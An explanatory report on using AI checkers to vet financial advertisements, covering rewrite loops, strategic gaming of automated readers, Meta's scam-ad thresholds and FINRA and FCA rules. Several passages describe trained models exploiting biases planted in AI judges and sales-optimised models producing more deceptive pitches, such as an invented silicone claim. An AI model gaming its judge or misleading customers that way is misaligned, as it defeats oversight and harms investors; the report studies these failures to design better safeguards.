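A judge that applies a checklist correctly can still reward worse text. In the same study, 90% of the checklists' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. When the model was trained with the stronger judge, reviewers using the medical checklists preferred its answers to the untrained model's on 86% of prompts. Reviewers without the checklists preferred the untrained model's answers on 78%, and rated the trained model's as less accurate and less concise. The reviewers were all AI models, not people. But a compliance checklist made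 up mostly of required statements could have a similar effect, leading a generator to write advertisements that include every warning but give a misleading overall impression.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on this kind of training, describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately added eight biases to judges. Models exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 training steps, but never exploited the other two. A loop with three or four rewrites probably finds fewer weaknesses than training does, unless the firm saves successful wording and reuses it in later drafts.

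### Pressure to sell

A marketing department also wants its advertisements to sell. To study how this goal affects a generator, El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, to write sales pitches for electronics. GPT-4o-mini played customers who chose between pairs of pitches, and the models learned from the winning pitches. In a second version of the training, the models also learned to predict the customers' comments.

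The study's summary states that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The results for Llama show that these figures come from different versions of the training.

| Llama learned from | Gain in win rate over the untrained model | Pitches with misrepresentation | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning pitches | 6.3 points | 2.28% to 2.41% | 5.7% |
| Winning pitches and comments | 5.9 points | 2.28% to 2.60% | 14.0% |

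"Sales" here means how often simulated customers preferred the trained model's pitch. The 14% rise in misleading pitches amounts to about three more per 1,000, and it may be noise. GPT-4o counted the misleading pitches three times for each model, and in two of the three counts it found 2.54% both before and after training.

Other results in the study are stronger. With a different set of simulated customers, the second version of the training raised Llama's misrepresentation rate from 2.44% to 3.58%, and every count after training was higher than every count before it. Qwen's rate rose from 0.91% to 1.43% with the first version, although its pitches hardly sold better. In a test with real people, the trained Llama's pitch won 56.2% of 925 comparisons, so the training made the text more persuasive. Training for sales probably increases misrepresentation somewhat, but the size of the effect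 is uncertain.

One trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. A checker without that description would have had no basis for flagging the claim. If a firm selects drafts for clicks after the checker has passed them, it may favour attractive but unsupported claims like this one. The incentive to select for clicks already exists. *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (2025) describes an online retailer's system that checks its advertisements with rules and a language model, and reports the system's success partly in clicks and sales.

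### What a rising approval rate means

Firms such as IG Group report that more of their material passes on the first attempt. This is useful because each rejection delays a campaign, but the pass rate also rises when drafts fit the checker better without being more compliant.

The next table shows two ways for first-time approval to rise from 79% to 87%. The checker wrongly flags 5% of compliant drafts throughout.

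| | Drafts with a violation | Miss rate | Approved first time | Violations approved per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 15% | 79% | 30 |
| The generator breaks fewer rules | 10% | 15% | 87% | 15 |
| The generator hides violations better | 20% | 55% | 87% | 110 |

The approval rate is the same in the last two rows, but the number of violations the checker approves has halved in one and nearly quadrupled in the other. Wahi's increase from 23.1% to 80.0% was of the second kind. A firm needs expert labels on a sample of approved drafts to tell the two apart.

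A higher pass rate from compliance staff who read drafts without seeing the checker's verdict would be better evidence of improvement than a higher pass rate from the checker. The firm should still compare pass rates for similar material, because a shift towards simpler advertisements would also raise them.

### Keeping the useful corrections

The case for the loop is strongest for faults with an obvious remedy, such as a missing firm name, a banned superlative or an omitted risk warning. Tencent's results for superlatives and the improved grammar in the essay experiment both fit this pattern. A judge can also stop a generator from spoiling good text. In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), a loop that ended when the judge detected no further improvement won up to 72.5% of comparisons against one that kept revising without a judge.

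Most of the benefit of repeated rewriting comes early. Hu and Tang had models repeatedly rewrite the instructions they used for classification and mathematics tasks. On one of the tasks, at least 75% of the first rewrites were improvements. Across all the tasks, only 4% to 39% of later rewrites were.

A firm therefore loses little by capping the number of attempts. In the example with 1,000 rejected drafts, stopping after three attempts leaves 167 for a person to handle. Seven more attempts would fix 74 of these but pass another 68 that still contain violations. Wahi also allows three attempts, and warns that a text accepted on the third may only be "better targeted" at the judge. The firm can record how many attempts each draft needed and have people first review those that passed on later attempts.

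A cap on rewrites doesn't help with violations that the checker misses on the first or second rewrite, so the firm also needs a final check outside the loop. The final checker should read only the finished draft and the product file, not the earlier versions or objections, much like the judge that read each essay on its own. If it rejects the draft, a person should take over. If its objections went back to the generator instead, the generator could keep rewriting until the draft passed this check too, even if violations remained.

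A second model of the same kind may share the first one's weaknesses, as the models in Zhou's panel did. Zhou found it more effective to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging. That judge passed only 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when it was told to rework the problem and compare results. A compliance checker could similarly use the product file alone to list what an advertisement must disclose, then compare the draft with that list. No one appears to have tested this on financial promotions, and it would help less in judging whether a promotion is "balanced", which has no single correct answer.

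Firms that tune the generator itself also need to test it on examples they didn't use for tuning. When Hu and Tang's loops used the same 16 examples to choose every rewrite, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on new examples. With 256 examples, the difference was 1 to 5 points. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused examples made the reported improvement accurate on average, though a single estimate could still be off by about 6 points.

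If the firm trains the generator against a judge, it can include some cases with known answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's reward kept rising while its accuracy collapsed, and supplying true answers for as little as 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. In compliance, experts would have to supply those answers.

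## Deliberate drafting to pass automated readers

A loop that rewrites drafts until they pass can produce a disguised violation without anyone intending it. Someone who knows how an automated reader judges text can also disguise a violation on purpose, by wording the text to get the verdict they want without changing what it means to human readers.

If the checker objects to the fund's promise of a "guaranteed 7% a year" and a copywriter deletes it, the copywriter has redrafted honestly, even if the only aim was to get the advertisement approved. If a generator happens to write "you can count on 7% a year" and the checker passes it, the violation has survived by accident. If the copywriter picks "count on" because the checker looks for "guaranteed", the drafting is deliberate. The wording may be identical in the last two cases, so nobody can tell from the text alone which one occurred. The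 evidence of intent is in earlier drafts, emails and the copywriter's instructions to the generator.

Companies can write for software without deceiving anyone. A company that labels the figures in its accounts so that software can find them, for example, helps its readers. Writing for software becomes a problem when it improves the software's assessment but not the facts as a person would understand them.

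### The logic of strategic classification

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, treat the problem as a game between a "Jury", which classifies, and a "Contestant", who wants to be accepted. Their opening example is a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books in the family home, because that number predicts success at school. Once parents know this, they can fill the attic with books that nobody reads. The game runs as follows:

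1. The Jury publishes a classifier, which accepts or rejects every possible input.
2. The Contestant, who starts with input *x*, may change it to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*).
3. The Contestant makes the cheapest change that wins acceptance, provided it costs less than acceptance is worth.
4. The Jury's score is the share of final verdicts that are correct for the original inputs.

An invented example shows how the classifier loses accuracy. A rule requires bond advertisements to explain adequately how investors could lose money. The classifier counts the sentences about risk and passes any advertisement with at least three. On 1,000 advertisements written before anyone knew how it worked, the classifier is right every time.

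The firm then publishes the cut-off. An extra sentence such as "All investments carry some risk" gives readers no new information, but it takes up space and costs the advertiser £200 in sales. Approval is worth £500, so an advertiser will add at most two such sentences to get it.

| Risk sentences in the original | Advertisements | Explains the risk adequately | Passes at a cut-off of 3 | Passes at a cut-off of 5 |
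|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | No | No | No |
| 1 | 100 | No | Yes, after adding 2 | No |
| 2 | 100 | No | Yes, after adding 1 | No |
| 3 | 300 | Yes | Yes | Yes, after adding 2 |
| 4 | 200 | Yes | Yes | Yes, after adding 1 |
| 5 or more | 200 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At the published cut-off of three sentences about risk, 200 inadequate advertisements pass and accuracy drops from 100% to 80%. Raising the cut-off to five restores accuracy to 100%, but only because 500 honest advertisers pad their texts, at a total cost of £160,000. If a vague sentence cost only £50, the cut-off would have to be 12, and few customers would read 12 sentences about risk.

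Hardt and colleagues prove that a shifted cut-off like this is close to the best the Jury can do when costs are "separable", which means they have this form:

*c*(*x*, *y*) = max{0, *c*₂(*y*) − *c*₁(*x*)}

Here *c*₁ and *c*₂ give each input a value, and the cost of a change is how much the new input's value exceeds the old one's. With costs of this form, the Jury can learn a nearly optimal cut-off from labelled examples. If costs can take any form, even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that always works. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the hardness result to local optima, which are classifiers that no small change would improve. Both hardness results concern the worst case, which a bank with a few dozen rules may never meet.

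The more useful lesson for a compliance department is to rely on features that are expensive to fake. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian website, half of them spam. They set the cost of each change by how much it would reduce the spammer's income. Removing a link cost ten times as much as altering the number of words, because the message might lose its purpose without the link. Their classifier beat a standard one even when there was little gaming and their cost estimates were wrong. However, they calculated how spammers would respond instead of observing real spammers.

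An advertiser loses almost nothing by adding "capital at risk" to a financial promotion, but dropping the promised 7% return removes the main reason to buy. A checker that gives more weight to the promise than to the warning should therefore be harder to game.

### Company filings and the published word list

The best field evidence of deliberate drafting comes from the reports that US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Investors have long used software to measure the tone of these reports by counting negative words, at first with a general dictionary from Harvard. Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, examined annual reports from 1994 to 2008 and found that almost three quarters of the words the dictionary counted as negative are not normally negative in finance. They published a list that suited financial text better, which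 companies could also read.

In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied whether companies then changed their wording. They estimated machine readership from the SEC's download records, counting a download as a machine's if the same internet address had fetched filings by more than 50 companies that day, or if the SEC had identified the visitor as a web crawler. By this measure, machine downloads rose from about 360,000 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016. The researchers used downloads of a company's earlier filings to forecast machine readership of its next one. They also used share ownership by investors with AI capabilities as a second measure of machine readership.

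Companies that expected more machine readers made their filings easier for software to process, which is a helpful way of writing for machines. A one standard deviation increase in expected machine downloads was associated with a 0.24 standard deviation increase in machine readability, which includes whether software can recognise a table.

After 2011, companies with many machine readers also used fewer words from Loughran and McDonald's negative list, compared with words that only the Harvard dictionary treats as negative. A one-standard-deviation increase in machine downloads was associated with a fall of about 0.1 percentage points in the listed words' share of the text. In a 50,000-word report, that is 50 fewer negative words, out of the roughly 500 to 1,000 that a typical filing of that length would contain.

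The comparison between the two lists addresses the simplest rival explanation, that the companies had better news to report, because better news should reduce negative words of both kinds. The comparison deals less well with the recovery from the 2008 financial crisis. As business improved, words about losses and defaults would fade faster than general negative words, which could produce the same result if the companies with the most machine readers also recovered fastest. Cao and colleagues partly answer this with a second event, the 2018 release of BERT, a Google language model that processes words in context. This event also supports the link between machine readership and the fall in measured negativity, and the crisis is unlikely to explain a change that late.

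A problem that is harder to resolve is that the study uses the Harvard dictionary to represent human readers. If most of the dictionary's negative words don't sound negative to an investor, as Loughran and McDonald found, then companies that avoided words on the financial list may have sounded more cheerful to people too. The study would still show that companies adapted to a published list, but not that the change affected only machine readers.

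Download records also show only roughly who is reading. Du and Tang (2025) point out in *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets* that a data vendor may download a file once and serve hundreds of clients, while a crawler that downloads many files may not belong to an important reader.

Even so, the effect varied across companies as strategic classification predicts. It was stronger among companies that needed outside finance, and so had more to gain, and among those that faced less risk of litigation. This does not prove that any filing was misleading, since a company can drop a negative word and still report the same fact.

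### Filings written for language models

A language model is harder to game than a word list, but it may still miss the bad news in a long filing. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that some companies, which it does not name, draft filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down unwelcome information. Its most concrete evidence is a class taught by Bradford Levy at the University of Chicago. Students reorder the sections of a filing, without rewriting them, to try to get a more favourable response from a model, and other students then try to undo the bias.

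Du and Tang's experiment shows how much the location of a fact can matter. They asked six models 432 questions about figures in filings, presenting the material in 12 ways. Accuracy was 47.2% when a keyword search chose the passages and 99.5% when the models received exactly the right text. They did not study intent, but a company could apparently disclose a figure in full and still leave many automated readers unable to find it. A document can also be easy for software to read but tiring for a person, since longer filings tended to be more accessible to software in 2024.

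Attempts to measure deliberate drafting directly are weak so far. In *The Risks of Algorithm-Written MD&As* (2025), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Keren Bar-Hava describes using ChatGPT and Gemini to score 80 management discussions from 20 large US companies. One score measured how far a text seemed optimised for machines, based on signs such as keywords, structured formatting and an impersonal tone. The other measured signs of manipulation, such as upbeat language despite poor results. The first score rose steadily between 2021 and 2024, and by 2024 more than 60% of the companies scored high on both. But ordinary corporate prose is also structured and impersonal. The two models mostly agreed, but this is weak confirmation because models from different companies share so many errors.

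Companies may also sound more positive simply because they now use AI to write. *The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure* found that after the release of GPT-4, AI-like text became more common in the prepared part of earnings calls, but not in managers' answers to questions. This text was more positive on average and expressed less uncertainty. *More Than Human* also found AI-written language more positive in calls from 2015 to 2024, but the language did not appear to help managers mislead investors, and managers with stronger reasons to mislead used less of it. A recent change in tone is therefore poor evidence that a company is deliberately writing to pass automated readers, unless the change matches what a particular automated reader scores highly.

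Omission is harder to detect than wording. Akyildirim, Danisman and Ongena (2025), in *AI Employment and Political Risk Disclosures in Earnings Calls*, propose two reasons why companies that use AI might say less about political risk. AI may help them avoid phrases that attract unfavourable attention, or help them manage the risk, which leaves less to disclose. Bertomeu, in *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing*, predicts that AI readers will encourage companies to withhold more, because readers who know that a model sometimes invents information will find silence less suspicious and give less credit for a mildly favourable disclosure.

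Environmental claims are a likely place for drafting aimed at passing automated readers, because misleading ones are common. *Detecting Greenwashing* (2025) cites an Australian review that found misleading environmental claims at 57% of 247 businesses, and an international review that found them on 40% of around 500 websites. It describes automated detection methods as fragmented. In *Discourse vs emissions*, Hassani, Bahini and Mushtaq (2025) used language models to classify the climate reports of 828 US companies. They found that a report's tone was a poor guide to whether the company had set numerical targets. They also found that many reports were similar in style, which they interpret as imitation.

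Companies that copy one another's reassuring phrases could make a tone-based checker useless without intending to. *Judging It, Washing It* (2025) is closer to the deliberate case because it studies language models both as judges of climate disclosures and as tools for polishing them, whether or not the aim is to mislead. There is still no direct evidence that companies word green claims to get past a particular detector.

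The laboratory evidence is clearer, because researchers have repeatedly changed an AI judge's verdict with text that did not improve the work for human readers. FinGuard's developers did not test their finance model against general methods of evasion.

### Fraudulent advertisements on Meta's platforms

Sellers of fake investments have the strongest incentive to get past an automated reader. Citing internal documents, Reuters journalists Horwitz and Tham reported that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, banned an advertiser only if its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. If an advertiser fell below that threshold but still seemed likely to be a scammer, Meta charged it higher ad rates as a penalty.

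According to internal Meta documents, users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, which brought in about $7 billion a year. The Reuters story that Gulf Times reprinted as *Internal documents show Meta is earning a fortune* also gives an internal projection of $16 billion, about 10% of Meta's revenue for 2024, but that figure includes advertisements for banned goods.

A threshold like this implies a view of how the two possible errors compare. If the estimated probabilities are accurate, banning an advertiser reduces the expected harm when the probability of fraud is above:

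harm of a wrongful ban ÷ (harm of a wrongful ban + harm of a missed fraudster)

A threshold of 95% is right only if banning an honest advertiser does 19 times as much harm as keeping a fraudster. Meta may not have reasoned this way, but a compliance department can set its threshold by comparing these harms. If it considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm, it should send a draft to a reviewer whenever the probability of a violation is above 9%. A high threshold also makes evasion easier, because a scammer with a score of 97% needs to lower it only slightly to stay on the platform. The higher rates discourage fraud only if they exceed what the fraud earns. Otherwise the scammer pays them and the platform makes more money.

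Meta disputes the impression that it tolerates scams. Fortune (2025) quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying that user reports of scam advertisements fell by "well over 50%" in 15 months. The fall may reflect real progress, but people report only the scams they recognise, so more convincing advertisements would also reduce reports.

On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta's handling of scam advertisements breaks the Digital Services Act. *European Commission: Meta likely broke the law by allowing scam ads* (Smalley, 2026) reports the Commission's view that Meta failed to take account of specific tactics. Some advertisements showed AI-generated public figures who claimed to have made money from bogus investments, and led to fake websites that pressed people for payment details. A text-only checker would miss much of this fraud because it is outside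 the advertisement's text. Meta can respond before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of Meta's worldwide turnover. *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the Commission also wants Meta to change its system.

In Britain, the consumer organisation Which? reports that more than half of the bank transfer scams recorded in 2023 began on Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp. That figure includes scams that did not begin with a paid advertisement. Public reports don't show how many scam advertisements got through because of their wording, how many because of the threshold, and how many because the fraud was on another website.

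### Secrecy, frequent changes and penalties

Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy about a checker's workings an unreliable defence, because the details may leak and outsiders can often work them out from the verdicts. If a checker compared a single score from 1 to 100 with a hidden cut-off, a drafter could find the cut-off from seven pass-or-fail verdicts on texts with known scores. An AI judge is harder to work out, but a marketing department that uses one daily sees hundreds of verdicts, often with explanations. Several firms may also use the same vendor's product, so a copywriter who changes jobs can take that knowledge to the new firm.

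Secrecy also makes it harder for honest writers to correct a failed draft, because they need to know why it failed. If firms are required to know the rules, the standard has to be public. The firm can still withhold the score, the threshold and the choice of drafts for a second check, much as a tax authority can publish the law without announcing whose return it will examine. A sensible approach is to show the writer only the rule and the passage that broke it.

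Frequently changing the checker makes what writers have learned about it less useful. The rules can stay public as long as only the method of detection changes. But the filings suggest that companies adapted to a word list and then to a language model, so the advantage may not last. Each new version also needs testing, and a draft that passed in March may fail in April under the same rule, which writers will reasonably resent. A firm could instead choose at random which of several checkers reads each draft. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) cites research in which randomised rules reduced the benefit of manipulation. The gain would be small if the checkers all missed the same disguises.

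Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's own proposal is to add audits and penalties. Their model separates honest improvement from faking, which Hardt and colleagues' game does not. Suppose that an audit detects a fake with probability *p*, and that being caught leaves the faker worse off than approval by an amount Δ. Faking stops being worthwhile when:

*p* × Δ ≥ cost of honest compliance − cost of faking

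If honest compliance would cost more than approval is worth, the formula uses the value of approval instead of the cost of compliance. In the paper's example, a loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or misreport assets at a cost of 0.2, and Δ is 2. The two options cost the same when the chance of detection is 20%. At 5%, misreporting has a total expected cost of 0.3, so the applicant lies. At 40%, it costs 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential.

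Suppose that honest wording would lose an advertiser £10,000 in sales, disguising a violation costs £500, and being caught would leave the firm £100,000 worse off. The disguise is profitable unless the chance of detection is at least 9.5%. If human reviewers read a random 2% of published advertisements and recognise 80% of the disguised violations, the chance of catching any single one is only 1.6%. But a firm that finds a profitable disguise will probably use it again, and over 100 advertisements the chance that reviewers catch at least one is about 80%. If they then search for the same wording and penalise every instance, the disguise becomes unprofitable.

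This defence fits financial regulation best because the penalty depends on whether the firm broke a public rule, regardless of the checker's verdict. Cao and colleagues found that the effect was weaker where litigation risk was higher, which suggests that companies do respond to such threats. However, the model assumes that firms know the chance of detection and weigh it rationally, and an anonymous scammer who can open a new account has little to fear from a fine.

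A regulator could also reach the same product of *p* and Δ with rare, severe penalties or with frequent, mild ones. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a decision maker who doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer rare, severe penalties, while one who counts that harm will prefer more detection and milder penalties. Experts disagree on how to apply a standard like "balanced", so false accusations are a real possibility, and frequent, mild penalties seem the better choice for most advertisers.

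## Human review and legal responsibility

A person who reviews a draft after the AI checker can catch violations that the checker missed. The reviewer may know that the fund being promoted had four bad years, or notice that an advertisement is misleading even though it includes every required warning. A regulator can also hold a person, but not a model, responsible for the decision. How much the reviewer adds depends on which drafts they see and how much the checker's verdict influences them.

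### Reading a draft that already has a verdict

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence or one's own judgement contradicts it. Psychologists who studied it in pilots distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, as when a compliance officer skims a misleading advertisement because the checker passed it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation, as when the officer deletes a correct statement because the checker flagged it.

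A conscientious reader can fall into this habit too. In the earlier example, 1,000 of 10,000 drafts contain a violation, and the checker catches 85% of violations and flags 5% of compliant drafts. It passes 8,700 drafts, of which 150 contain a violation, so someone who rereads the passed drafts will find nothing wrong about 98 times in 100. If only 1% of all drafts contain a violation, one passed draft in 628 contains one.

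Let *h* be the share of the checker's misses that a person would catch by reading carefully, and *d* the share of passed drafts on which the person simply accepts the verdict. The share of the checker's misses that also get past the person is:

1 − *h*(1 − *d*)

Suppose *h* is 80%. A reader who never defers to the checker lets through 30 of the 150 misses, one who defers half the time lets through 90, and one who defers 90% of the time lets through 138. The value of *h* may be lower than 80% on these drafts, because whatever made them hard for the checker could make them hard for people.

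When a checker is weak, a reviewer who defers to it can cancel its benefit. On the rough estimate given earlier, Capital One's pipeline would miss about a third of violations, or 340 of the 1,000. A careful reviewer who caught 80% working alone would release 200. If the same reviewer worked after the checker and deferred to it half the time, they would release 204, even if they upheld every correct flag. If they never deferred, they would release 68.

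These values of *d* are invented, but the FCA's review of approvers found a similar habit in firms that relied on templates, with no AI involved. The simplest precaution is to have readers record their own verdict before they see the checker's result. This saves no reading time, but it keeps the reader's verdict independent and makes disagreements visible.

### Reviewing flags, risky drafts or everything

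To save reading time, a firm has to choose which drafts no person will read. The table compares three choices for the same 10,000 drafts. It assumes that the firm can identify 2,000 high-risk drafts in advance, perhaps those with performance figures, and that these contain 600 of the 1,000 violations. It also assumes that the checker performs equally well on high-risk drafts and the rest, and that the reader upholds every correct flag.

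| What a person reads | Drafts read | Violations released by a careful reader | Violations released if the reader accepts half of the passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged drafts only | 1,300 | 150 | 150 |
| All high-risk drafts and any others that are flagged | 2,720 | 78 | 114 |
| Every draft | 10,000 | 30 | 90 |

A person who reads only flagged drafts can't catch any of the 150 violations that the checker missed, however skilled they are, because they never see those drafts. They can only uphold or overrule the checker's objections. Overruling removes false alarms, but it can also release real violations. If the reader wrongly dismissed 5% of the 850 correct flags, the firm would release about 193 violations in total. A firm that describes this arrangement as human oversight has nobody reviewing the drafts that the checker passes.

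In this example, reviewing by risk is a much better use of time than reading every draft. It requires reading 1,420 more drafts than reviewing only the flagged ones and stops 72 more violations, or one for every 20 extra drafts. Reading all the remaining drafts would stop another 48, or one for every 152. Reading the risky drafts carefully also releases fewer violations than reading every draft but deferring to the AI check half the time.

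The advantage depends on sorting the drafts well. If the high-risk group contained only 200 of the 1,000 violations, its proportional share, a person would read 3,040 drafts and the firm would still release 126 violations. The sorting also has to be independent of the checker. If the same model decides both whether a draft is risky and whether it breaks a rule, it may underestimate the risk of the drafts whose violations it misses. Ordinary code can do some of the sorting, for example by sending a person every draft that contains a percentage.

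### FINRA's July 2026 proposal

Under current American rules, a registered principal has to approve most retail communications before use. A broker-dealer therefore couldn't normally let marketers who aren't registered principals approve their own promotions with a checker, as the British broker Trade Nation does. The firm also remains responsible for its communications when it uses a checker, because FINRA considers its rules technologically neutral.

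The proposal in Notice 26-14, published on 9 July 2026, would replace approval of every retail communication with written procedures that determine which categories need approval. The procedures would have to suit the firm's business, size and structure, according to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The new standard would closely resemble the existing one for institutional communications but would add eight factors for firms to consider. The right-hand column below lists suggested sources of information on each factor.

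| Risk factor, in brief | Where the answer is |
|---|---|
| Complexity of the product and the firm's familiarity with it | Product file and the firm's experience |
| Qualifications of the people who prepared or endorsed the communication | Staff and contractor records |
| Whether it makes a recommendation or promotes the firm's products or services | The draft |
| Whether it promotes an affiliate's or another company's product | The draft and the product file |
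| Whether it appears tailored to a particular audience or person | The draft and the generator's instructions |
| Performance data, rankings or comparisons | The draft |
| Medium and method of distribution | Distribution plan |
| Past problems with similar communications | Review history |

Only some of these factors are visible in the text, so software that assigns a risk level needs access to the firm's records, just as a checker does. A firm could reasonably add other factors to the list, such as whether a model wrote the draft and how often that model's earlier drafts broke a rule.

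Under the proposal, it would matter less whether 1,000 personalised letters count as correspondence or as one retail communication, because similar supervisory standards would apply to both. FINRA would also stop distinguishing static social media posts, which now need approval, from interactive ones, which do not, because the distinction has become hard to apply.

A firm that stopped reviewing every retail communication in advance would have to train its staff in the procedures and document the training. It would also need surveillance and follow-up to make sure they followed the procedures, and would have to show FINRA evidence of this on request. A principal would still have to review research reports for retail investors before first use and approve anything the firm filed with FINRA.

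New firms, whose filings fail most often, would be supervised more closely. Their year of compulsory advance filing would start with their first filing instead of their membership date. New firms that filed made their first filing an average of 111 business days after joining, more than two fifths of the way through the year. Only 153 of 339 new members filed anything under this requirement between 2023 and 2025.

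Another change would let firms file investment company advertisements containing their own performance rankings or comparisons up to ten business days after first use, instead of before it. FINRA considers the risk small because 13% of these filings were noncompliant, compared with 24% of everything filed before use. That comparison makes these filings look less risky than they are, because new firms account for most of the 24% and the rate for the rest is about 6%. With ten business days to file and an average of 15 more for FINRA's review, a misleading ranking could remain in use for about five weeks before the firm received FINRA's response.

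FINRA accepts that generative AI tools can be part of a reasonably designed supervisory system if they are "vetted, tested and monitored". It suggests that firms consider governance for accuracy problems, such as hallucinations (invented statements), and the qualifications of the people who supervise or validate the tool. It doesn't set a minimum share of violations that a checker must catch or require a particular test. Two firms could therefore both have "tested" checkers even if one misses 5% of violations and the other misses a third, although an examiner might argue that procedures relying on the second were not reasonably designed.

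FINRA doesn't expect a material loss of investor protection, because the content standards and the firm's responsibility would stay the same. That suggests firms will still want to comply, but it doesn't show how many violations principals currently stop, and neither do FINRA's filing figures. In the notice, FINRA asks firms how they use AI to write, supervise, review and approve communications, and requests data where possible.

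### Support and objections

Some of the support came from people who do this work. Mannello, a senior advertising supervision principal, argued that firms should be free to focus their reviews where they most benefit compliance and investors. ICFDT (2026), a body that certifies derivatives professionals, also argued that uniform approval gives a routine market commentary the same attention as a sales pitch for a complex product.

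ICFDT was mainly concerned about the factor on the preparer's qualifications. It predicted that firms would copy this factor into their manuals and then ignore it, because they could not show an examiner how they had applied it. A model has no professional qualifications, so ICFDT wants FINRA to look at the person who performed or supervised the validation and have the firm record their name. It also wants firms to give more weight to credentials that an independent body can confirm and withdraw. ICFDT sells such credentials and acknowledged that it would benefit.

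Recording the name of the person who validated a generator takes little effort and is probably worth doing, but it would mean less than a principal's name does today. The principal has approved a particular advertisement, while the person who validated the generator may be responsible for 10,000 advertisements without having read any.

Arroyave, a consultant who previously worked on compliance technology at a broker-dealer, supported the change but thought FINRA had said too little about AI that reviews communications. He wants firms to validate these tools, record which model version assessed each communication, monitor false alarms and misses, set clear thresholds for sending a case to a person, and make someone accountable. Without such rules, he warned, a checker could fail unnoticed while the firm formally complied with the rule. The argument is persuasive because the checker's own records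 don't show what it missed, so a firm can't tell from a log of passes whether the checker works.

Arroyave also pointed out that a checker can't review a message that the firm never captured. Firms depend on vendors to collect messages from each new platform, and a platform can break the connection by changing its software. If a firm captured 95% of its messages and the checker caught 85% of the violations in those, it would catch about 81% of all violations, but a test on the archived messages would still show 85%. He proposed minimum technical standards or a safe harbour (protection from penalties) for firms that had tested and monitored their vendors properly.

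He also recommended sending ambiguous or slang-heavy language to a qualified person by default, because AI often misreads it. He gave examples, such as traders saying they "got murdered" on a position, but no test results. Current models probably understand most such phrases, so missing facts are a better reason to involve a person.

A more radical view is that firms should supervise the model rather than individual messages, because approving one of 10,000 messages gives little assurance about the others. A firm would test how often the model makes prohibited claims or omits risks before using it. The firm would then monitor the output, send risky messages to human reviewers, and have staff independent of the marketing department challenge the results. Banks already manage the risk of other important models in much this way.

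Testing the model can reveal patterns across messages, such as a bias towards winning funds, and help a firm decide which messages to read. It also makes it harder to change the model without anyone retesting it. But the content standards apply to each communication, so testing the model doesn't make any particular message compliant. A generator that breaks a rule in 1% of drafts may be better than most copywriters, but it still produces about 100 violations in 10,000 messages, some of which may mislead customers.

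Investor advocates had already objected to related FINRA reforms. PIABA (2025), an association of lawyers who represent investors, opposed reducing on-site inspections of remote offices, citing brokers who had run Ponzi schemes from such offices. NASAA (2026), which represents state securities regulators, said it could not support a separate proposal on performance projections without better protection for retail investors. Both letters raise the concern that a firm given more freedom to supervise itself may discover misconduct only after it has harmed someone, though neither letter was about AI checkers.

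### The October change to projections

Comments on Notice 26-14 closed on 11 September 2026. The following month, the SEC approved the separate change on projections. Almazora (2026), in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule*, explains that broker-dealers will be able to show projected performance or targeted returns under three conditions:

1. The firm has written policies reasonably designed to ensure that the communication is relevant to the likely finances and objectives of its intended audience.
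2. The audience gets enough information to understand the projection's assumptions, risks and limitations.
3. The firm keeps records of where the projection came from.

FINRA expects firms to send projections only to investors with the resources and expertise to evaluate them, and generally not to the public. The fund manager's public "7% a year" would therefore still be a problem, but a properly explained 7% target might be acceptable in a document for pension funds. A checker that reads only the draft can test the second condition but not the other two. It may also flag every projection if it still relies on the old rule.

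Some broker-dealers distribute projections prepared by fund sponsors. According to Almazora, FINRA would not generally expect the broker-dealers to verify every assumption, but they would have to evaluate the source and assess whether the available information supports the projection. An AI checker could help by comparing the figures with the sponsor's documents, but a person would still have to decide whether the sponsor is credible.

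The change also shows how slowly these reforms can move. FINRA first suggested it in February 2017. SEC staff approved a narrower version in July 2024, but the commission suspended that approval days later. FINRA filed again in February 2026. After comments, it dropped two prescribed disclosures and an explicit requirement for a reasonable basis, so the final version was looser in those respects than the one NASAA had declined to support. The July proposal on principal approval would also need the SEC's agreement.

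### What British regulators expect

In Britain, only authorised firms can approve financial promotions, so a software vendor can't approve one merely by running it through a checker. The most direct official guidance on such products is *Advertising Financial Promotions* (2025), from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together several British regulators. A company developing an AI platform to assess marketing and recommend changes had asked how much human oversight it would need, and the FCA and Ofcom, the communications regulator, answered in January 2025.

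The FCA answered that its rules do not generally require or prohibit any particular technology. A firm may use AI to review its marketing but remains responsible for making sure the content complies. It must also satisfy itself that its specific use of the software is consistent with the rules that apply to it, which differ between firms.

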